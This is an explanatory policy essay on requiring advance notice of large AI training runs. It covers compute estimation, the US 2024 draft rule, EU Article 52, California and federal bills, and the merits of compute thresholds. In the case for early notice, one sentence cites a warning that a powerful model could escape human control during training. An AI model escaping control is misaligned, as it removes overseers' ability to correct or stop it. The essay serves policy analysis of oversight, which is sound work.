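# Advance notice of large AI training runs: what it could achieve and whether it can work

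## What a large training run is, and what notice before it would mean

Advance notice of an AI training run is a report that a developer sends to an outside body, usually a government, before it starts the computation that produces a new model. The recipient could also be an auditor, an evaluator who works inside the company, or the cloud firm that rents out the chips. The developer states how large the run will be, when it will begin, roughly what data and methods it will use, and what precautions it plans to take. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, lists this as "pre-registration of large training runs".

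Until recently, governments got no such notice. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the US government typically learned of an advanced model when the developer announced it to the public, and only the companies knew the details of their runs. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report current or planned training. How useful such a report can be depends on what the developer has already decided when it files, which depends on the sequence of the work.

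### From first experiments to release

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens (each a word or part of one), measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. A training run is all of that computation for one model, planned and started as one project.

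Developers begin with small models because the main run costs too much to serve as an experiment. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this in unusual detail. The team fitted a rule for how large the adjustments should be in models of different sizes. It then chose its mix of web text, code and other material based on the benchmark scores it predicted for the full-size model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes much the same method at Meta, where researchers trained several small models on each candidate mix and extrapolated to a large one. The fitted formulas used for these predictions, which relate a model's size, data or computation to its errors, are called scaling laws.

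This exploratory work takes up most of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6% and 12.3%, with wide error bars. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The final runs' share of actual computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, a notice scheme that covers only the final run would miss much of a developer's computing.

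The developer also has to secure chips on a scale that is hard to hide from suppliers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some developers rent computing capacity, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX. The supplier then knows how much capacity a developer has booked, but not necessarily what the developer will use it for.

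The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. This stage takes most of the computation in a typical run. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully selected data in a stage the team calls mid-training. *No Second Run* (2026), a paper on how far AI can improve its own training, says that a pretraining run at the frontier takes months and that the developer cannot repeat it. But the developer saves copies of the model during the run, known as checkpoints, and can test those before the run ends.

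A pretrained model knows a lot but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and sharpens particular skills. For its largest model, the K2 team trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning. The model tried tasks such as searching or using software tools, an automatic check scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had worked. The team then merged the specialists into one model and used worked demonstrations to correct the remaining weaknesses. All this took only 13.3 days, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review, describes developers' improvements as increasingly concentrated in post-training. When a developer files a notice before pretraining, it may therefore still have to settle much of what will determine the model's final abilities.

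Testing continues throughout and, in the K2 team's account, ends with a safety check. The developer may then release the model to the public or first use it inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the second option internal deployment and found that governance of it appeared to be absent. Some models are only ever deployed this way. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

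A developer can hold back any one of these stages while the others continue, as Anthropic did in late 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, paused some launches, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors. The pretraining delay was hard for outsiders to judge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the news on the forum LessWrong, where one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would now turn its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. A body that already held a dated plan for the run could have answered that question.

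### Measuring the size of a run

The usual measure of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. FLOP alone is an amount of work.) For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The count leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the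 passages the model reads. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 2020 paper also left the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position out of N, while a well-known 2022 study counted all parameters. For very large models the difference is slight.

Meta's Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model, makes a good worked example because Meta published all the numbers. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

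6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The recurring legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so this run used nearly four times the lower one and a little over a third of the higher one.

Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. For these, N usually counts only that active fraction, as it does in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, has about 376 billion parameters (excluding those for vocabulary) but uses only 23.6 billion of them per token. With the active count, its pretraining comes to about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well under 10^25. Using the total by mistake would give 3.4 × 10^25.

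The formula is useful for advance notice because a developer chooses both N and D, and so can calculate C before training starts, though it can't work out the model's abilities that early. The formula is less complete for reinforcement learning, where the model also uses computation to generate its own attempts.

### Notice, waiting period, licence and pre-release test

People often confuse these. To see the difference, suppose a developer plans to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March and release the model in the autumn.

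Under plain notice, a developer files a report on 15 February and starts training on 1 March, whether or not anyone has read the report. The recipient learns about the run but gains no new power. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes what a fairly full report would include: the model's architecture, the computation, how the developer collects and filters data, its use of human feedback, and its training objectives and techniques. Under that proposal, this information would go only to governments, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts.

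The registry that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023 is similar to advance notice. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) describes registration as "just disclosure", confidential to the government, with no standard to meet or test to pass. But the registry covers models that developers want to deploy, and developers would have to report what tests they have run and what they know of the model's capabilities, which they could do only once the model existed. Unlike plain notice, the scheme would also require commercial buyers to check that a model was registered and allow the government to suspend the registration.

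With a 30-day waiting period, the developer that files on 15 February may not start until 17 March. During that month the recipient can ask questions or use another legal power if it has one, but if it does nothing, the run goes ahead. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a voluntary wait of this type, but it comes after training instead of before.

Under a licensing rule, unlike a notice rule, a training run cannot start until the regulator approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system, in which the developer submits a "Training Authorization Application" with a full specification of the architecture and training data, the precise number of operations, and the setting in which it plans to deploy the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to develop a model from a licence to release it, and suggests that the first could depend on security against theft and on a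 risk assessment before each new run. It cites as a precedent experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) objects that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to set up, and that the burden would fall hardest on developers with few resources.

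Most current rules concern pre-release testing, which happens after training. In the invented case, evaluators get the finished model in late summer and probe it for dangerous abilities, so they don't need to forecast anything. By then, however, the model already exists, and the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks.

These arrangements can be combined, and some supporters see notice as the first step towards something stronger. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a path in which companies first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need approval for particular runs. He distinguishes these requirements from "release gate" regulation, which relies on tests of the model itself. Someone who opposes licensing may therefore oppose even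 a minimal notice requirement because they expect it to become stricter.

### The case for and against early notice

Supporters of advance notice want time to act before a dangerous model exists. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that as long as scale drives progress, governments can roughly predict from a run's inputs how big an advance the new model will be, so they can prepare for the risks and concentrate on the few companies involved. Waiting for release may be too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* supports regulating development as well as deployment, partly because thieves can steal a model, or its developer can use it internally, before release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete. Belfield complains that we often discover what a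 system can do only after someone has trained or even deployed it. Some precautions also do little good unless they are in place early. Anthropic gave the security of its model's weights, the files that hold the trained parameters, as a main reason for delaying pretraining, and a government could ask about precautions like this at the notice stage.

One argument against notice before a run is that little is known at that point about what the model will be able to do. Hadfield, who favours registration, writes that we cannot predict how these models will perform at scale, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concedes that new abilities can surprise even the developers. Caputo adds that the size of a run is a poorer guide to a model's abilities when gains come from elsewhere. He wrote in January 2025, when many people thought pretraining was nearing its limits. Developers have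 continued pretraining since, but his point still matters because post-training has grown. A detailed notice could also leak, revealing some of the methods that developers protect with trade secret law and confidentiality agreements. They have good reason to protect them if Denain and Wu are right that a rival who learned what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Plans can also change, so a notice that was accurate when the developer filed it could be out of date before the run began. The K2 team updated its data mix partway through pretraining its largest model, and Anthropic delayed the start of a run by six weeks or more.

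## Laws and proposals that require notice before training

The United States and the European Union have both written rules that could give them notice of a large training run before it starts. The American scheme lasted from October 2023 to January 2025 and produced only a survey and a draft regulation. The EU rule is in force, but it allows some notices to arrive after training has begun. Most other laws and bills, including the American measures of 2026, apply to models that already exist.

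### The American scheme of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could be very good at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights from attack, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

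The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from companies for national defence. The reasons the Department gave in the Federal Register (2024) follow from that law. Officials wanted to know whether defence manufacturers could count on a supply of such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products, and how an enemy might use them. The Department did not list stopping a dangerous run among its aims, and one aim was to find out whether it should stimulate development.

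The Department began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the Department that runs export controls, calls this a pilot in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Major developers and computing providers had answered by September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so outsiders can't tell how many companies reported a run they had not yet started, or whether anyone in government used the information.

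The draft rule of September 2024 would have made reporting routine. It covered US companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone else in the country. They would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the building or acquisition of any computing cluster that had fast links between its machines and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The draft counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the formula C = 6ND does. It defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning after pretraining, but had no rule for adding up the operations used in the different stages of training one model.

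The cluster trigger gave the government a second and possibly earlier signal. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40% of it the same job would take 29 days. The rule would therefore have covered any well-connected cluster that could finish a reportable run in about a month, even if the owner had not decided what to train there. It would also have covered cloud firms that train no models themselves.

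Companies would have filed by email four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing everything they planned for the next six months. A run planned well ahead would first appear in a filing three to six months before it began. Suppose the invented developer wants to start a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March. If it had decided by 15 October, it would have reported the run that day, four and a half months ahead. But if it decided on 20 January, the next filing date would be 15 April, more than six weeks after the run began. The draft did not separately require companies to report plans made between filing dates.

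The first filing could be very short because the Bureau would follow up with questions on planned training, security, ownership of the weights, test results and anything else relevant to national security. The company then had 30 days to respond, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clear up any further points. The Bureau had no deadline for sending its questions. If it had written to the invented developer on 1 February, about two weeks after a January filing, the answers would have been due on 3 March, two days into the run. Once a company had reported something, it had to file every quarter until it had gone seven consecutive quarters with nothing to report.

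The draft gave the Bureau no power over the run itself, so a company could start on schedule before answering the Bureau's questions, as long as it met the deadline for answering. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), another law firm's analysis, gives the penalty for failing to report as a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of such a run, but the prison term is a serious penalty. Mayer Brown also expected the reports to inform later policy and thought they might lead to further licensing controls.

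Few companies would have had to file. The Department estimated that "between zero and 15" were over the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Meta's Llama 3 405B, for instance, would have needed no report. The Department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 had to file.

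Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule, and it does not appear to have issued one since. Caputo noted soon afterwards that many rules stemming from the order stayed in place until agencies rescinded them, but this one had never taken effect. The Defense Production Act is separate from the order, so a later administration could revive the survey without a new statute, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act.

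### The European Union's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failures or misuse could do large-scale harm. The provider of such a model (the company responsible for it) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

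Article 52 of the Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model crosses the compute threshold. The two weeks can begin earlier, when "it becomes known" that the threshold "will be met", in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers can know this before training is *complete*, because developers plan training carefully and set aside computing resources in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission goes further and expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

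So the Commission may receive a notice before a run, but the law doesn't guarantee it. If the invented developer settles its plan on 1 February, it must report by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. If it instead plans a run of only 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decides on 25 February to make it three times as large, the deadline is 11 March, ten days after training starts. The developer may still begin on 1 March, because Article 52 gives it two weeks to report but doesn't make it wait for the Commission to review the notice. There is also some room for argument about when a company "knows" something. A company that treats its plans as unsettled until the last moment can shorten the notice, although the duty to estimate before pretraining makes that harder to defend.

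The notice must contain only the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which for a planned run is mainly an estimate of its computation. Article 52 does not require the provider to give a start date, the location of the chips or the precautions it has taken. The provider may argue that its model should be exempt from the classification because it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, but if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Training continues while the Commission decides how to classify the model. The Commission may also classify a model on its own initiative if it learns of one that nobody has notified.

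The duty falls on companies that place models on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include models that a company uses internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that a developer trains abroad and keeps for its own research. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, so most fine-tuning does not trigger the duty.

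There is little official evidence that the rule produces notices. In its questions and answers on enforcement, the European Commission lists notification among the things providers have had to do since August 2025. It says the AI Office, its unit for these rules, has since received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. But there seems to be no public count of notifications, let alone one that separates notices sent before a run from those sent during it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would help outsiders see which models it knows about, but not when it first heard of them.

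The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies and concerned safety, security and copyright. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about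 safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these accounts mentions a penalty for a late or missing notice, so it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce that duty.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus but kept the notification duty. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which follows the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, still includes the two-week rule, even for thresholds that a model has not yet reached.

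### State laws and a British promise

California came close to enacting a law on the start of training. Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It listed what a developer would have to do "before beginning to initially train" such a model. One requirement, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) singles out, was the ability to shut the model down completely and promptly. The developer would also have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to ask whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

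This would have been partial notice. The Attorney General would have received a document that a developer had to produce before its first covered run, and could have guessed from it that a run was coming. But the bill did not require the date or size of that run, and a protocol written for several models would not have revealed when each one started. The bill's main purpose was to make developers take precautions in time, whether or not an official was monitoring them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

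Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and contains no comparable list of duties before training. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model, so some duties can apply during a run, but none requires the company to announce the run.

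*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence that later laws can use. A notice before training would fit this approach fairly easily, since it also produces information without setting a standard, but California left it out. The report says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, also centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports and does not require notice of individual runs.

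In Britain, the Labour Party came much closer to promising advance notice. In February 2024, while Labour was in opposition, its technology spokesman Peter Kyle said that a Labour government would require companies to report plans to develop AI systems above a certain level of capability, and to test them under independent oversight. A capability threshold would have been awkward to apply before training, when nobody can yet measure what the model can do. The party's manifesto that June was less specific, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election in July, but ministers repeatedly postponed the bill and had not introduced it by the end of 2025.

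### The American measures of 2026

Federal policy returned to advanced models in 2026, this time with a focus on release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which can only be run on a working model. Developers can also ask whether a model "under development" qualifies, so an agency might see a checkpoint from the middle of a run, but the order creates no way to report a run that has not started. It also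 states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing a model. A duty only to notify the government would be neither a licence nor a permit, but the order does not impose one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models, again around the time of public release. In October the details of the new framework were still not public, and it was unclear which models it covered. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nonetheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system in its headline. The argument over how voluntary the scheme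 is, however, concerns the release of models rather than their training.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. The auditors might well see training plans, but none of the announced deadlines is for telling the government about a training run.

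The FRONTIER Act has the most to do with training of the bills before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a "large" developer as one that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" developer as one that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

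Under one clause of the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and paid a fee. The statement lists the developer's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but not its training runs. The developer renews it once a year or when something material changes, so a company could file in January and start three runs by December without mentioning any of them. A new developer may even start training before it files, because a company counts as a frontier developer only once it has started training a frontier model, and then has 90 days to register. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the bill's other reporting rules.

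The bill would nevertheless let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The 2024 draft rule and SB 53 include no such power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. The Secretary could therefore halt a training run, but developers would not have to notify the Department before starting one.

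The Department might learn of a training run in other ways. Large developers would have to send it a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent assessor with access to their records and staff, and the assessor would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who reads a company's planning documents could learn of a run months ahead, so the assessor, rather than the government, would be best placed to receive advance notice. But the assessor's reports have to cover the adequacy of the company's safeguards, and the bill does not require the assessor to pass on training schedules.

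The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including the disclosure of information about a model's training where this relates to catastrophic risk. That ban would probably cover a state law requiring notice of large runs for safety reasons. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois statute. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the United States would have a federal register of companies but no federal requirement to give notice of runs, and states would have little scope to impose one.

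Other bills are less closely tied to the start of training. A 2025 bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and other materials on request, which presupposes that a model exists. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties that Mills puts at up to $250,000 per violation per day. The board could be a natural recipient of training notices if Congress required them.

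These laws and proposals require much less than some supporters of early notice want. Belfield would eventually add a safety argument to the notice, covering the model's expected capabilities and risks, the developer's information security and its testing plans, much like the safety cases that nuclear power plant operators must make. The questions in the 2024 draft rule would have covered security, but they did not list expected capabilities. Article 52 provides for a discussion of capabilities only when a provider wants to argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties.

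The table compares the main measures. It leaves out the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, and the White House accord, whose announced terms have no trigger tied to a model.

| Measure and status | Trigger | Timing | What the developer provides | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department rule (draft of 2024, never final) | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Notice of the activity, then answers on plans, security, weights and test results | Ask further questions and seek penalties for not reporting; cannot delay the run |
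| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | 10^25 FLOP, reached or expected | Within two weeks of knowing; may come before or after the start | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, and any arguments against classification | Classify and evaluate the model, fine the company, restrict or recall the model; no waiting period before training |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Before initial training | A safety protocol with sensitive parts removed | The Attorney General could sue over violations; no approval needed |
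| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties for large companies | At release, after incidents, and at regular intervals | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Seek fines; no notice of runs |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary, June 2026) | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Access to the model | Test the model and help choose who gets early access |
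| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | More than 10^26 operations; registration for large companies | Company registration, renewed every year | Names, offices, owners and contacts | Suspend development if there is an imminent catastrophic risk; no notice of runs |

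## Deciding which runs must be notified

A developer has to be able to tell whether a notice rule applies before there is a model to test, which rules out most measures that track danger closely. This is the main reason lawmakers keep choosing training computation, even though few people think it measures danger well.

### The case for computation, and the case against

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a detailed defence of using training compute to decide which runs must be notified. A developer can estimate the FLOP before training, and it has good commercial reasons to get the estimate right, because a leading run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million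 for 10^26, at a price they call optimistic. Outsiders such as cloud firms can also check how much compute a run used without seeing the model's design or data.

Computation is more loosely connected with danger. It correlates with loss (how badly the model predicts text), loss correlates with the model's abilities, and those abilities correlate with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call computation "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and would base the precautions required of the developer on tests of the finished model. Such a filter suits a rule that requires only notice, because an unnecessary notice does little harm.

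The best-known objection comes from Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points out that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. She also argues that better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. Finally, she doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If no one can, there is no way to know whether a threshold is in the right place.

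Hooker's examples are weaker evidence against a notice rule than they look. They compare models by parameter count, not training computation, and a small model can take a great deal of computation if its developer trains it on enough text. They also compare newer models with older ones, but a notice rule can work as long as each year's most capable models mostly come from that year's largest runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument, acknowledging that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but maintaining that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation. Hooker's objection to the specific thresholds is harder to answer. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) repeats it two years later, finding no strong technical basis for the thresholds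 in American and European law.

Some critics of compute thresholds accept them only for requiring notice. The essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* expects thresholds to fail as a basis for more demanding rules, but calls them "fine" for getting the leading developers to talk to the government about their plans, which is roughly what notice alone does.

### Two ways to estimate a run

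The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and expects 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 87 days.

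The other method starts from the model's architecture and counts the training operations. For an ordinary language model, the formula is C = 6ND. Training a model that uses a trillion parameters per token on 50 trillion tokens also takes 3 × 10^26 operations.

A developer can use either method in advance, but the architecture method is better for a notice because the hardware method requires a guess about utilisation. If the chips in the example reach only 30% utilisation, the run needs 116 days, and a developer that had booked 87 days would finish only three quarters of it. Once training starts, the hardware method becomes easier because the developer can take the numbers from its logs.

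The compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate beforehand. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. If the model generates four attempts for every one it trains on, each token it trains on takes 14N operations in total, more than twice what the formula gives. The developer may not know that ratio until it has tried the method at scale.

Hooker warns that laws leave too much undefined about how to count a run's computation, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, asks governments to define it more clearly. Heim and Koessler worry less about small differences in method. The computation in leading runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so an error of 20% or 30% equals a month or two of growth. Their view is reasonable for a run far above the threshold, but an error of that size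 could decide whether a company planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations must notify under a threshold of 10^26.

### Too many models, or too few

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26, according to the Center for Data Innovation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from estimates that two public models were above 10^26 and about 30 were above 10^25 by April 2025.

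They forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To get these figures, Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total AI computation, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training computation among models of different sizes in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training computation went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest. The database behind the forecast includes only models notable for something such as their cost, citations or use, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

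The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth between those points would give between 55 and 105 at the end of 2028, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. That is close to Kumar and Manning's median, though both forecasts rest on Epoch AI's data. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that only the largest current runs reach 10^26. This fits the low early numbers in both forecasts, but it is a weak test of them because it isn't a count.

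The growth matters less for notice than for heavier duties. Even 81 models over several years would mean a manageable number of short reports, many from the same few companies. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax", but it has in mind audits and risk frameworks as well as reports. A bigger problem for a notice scheme is that officials may stop reading closely if most notices concern ordinary models. The forecast also covers only released models, while developers could have to give notice of models that they later abandon or keep for internal use.

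A threshold can also miss capable models. As methods improve, a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that work after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would, so they suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

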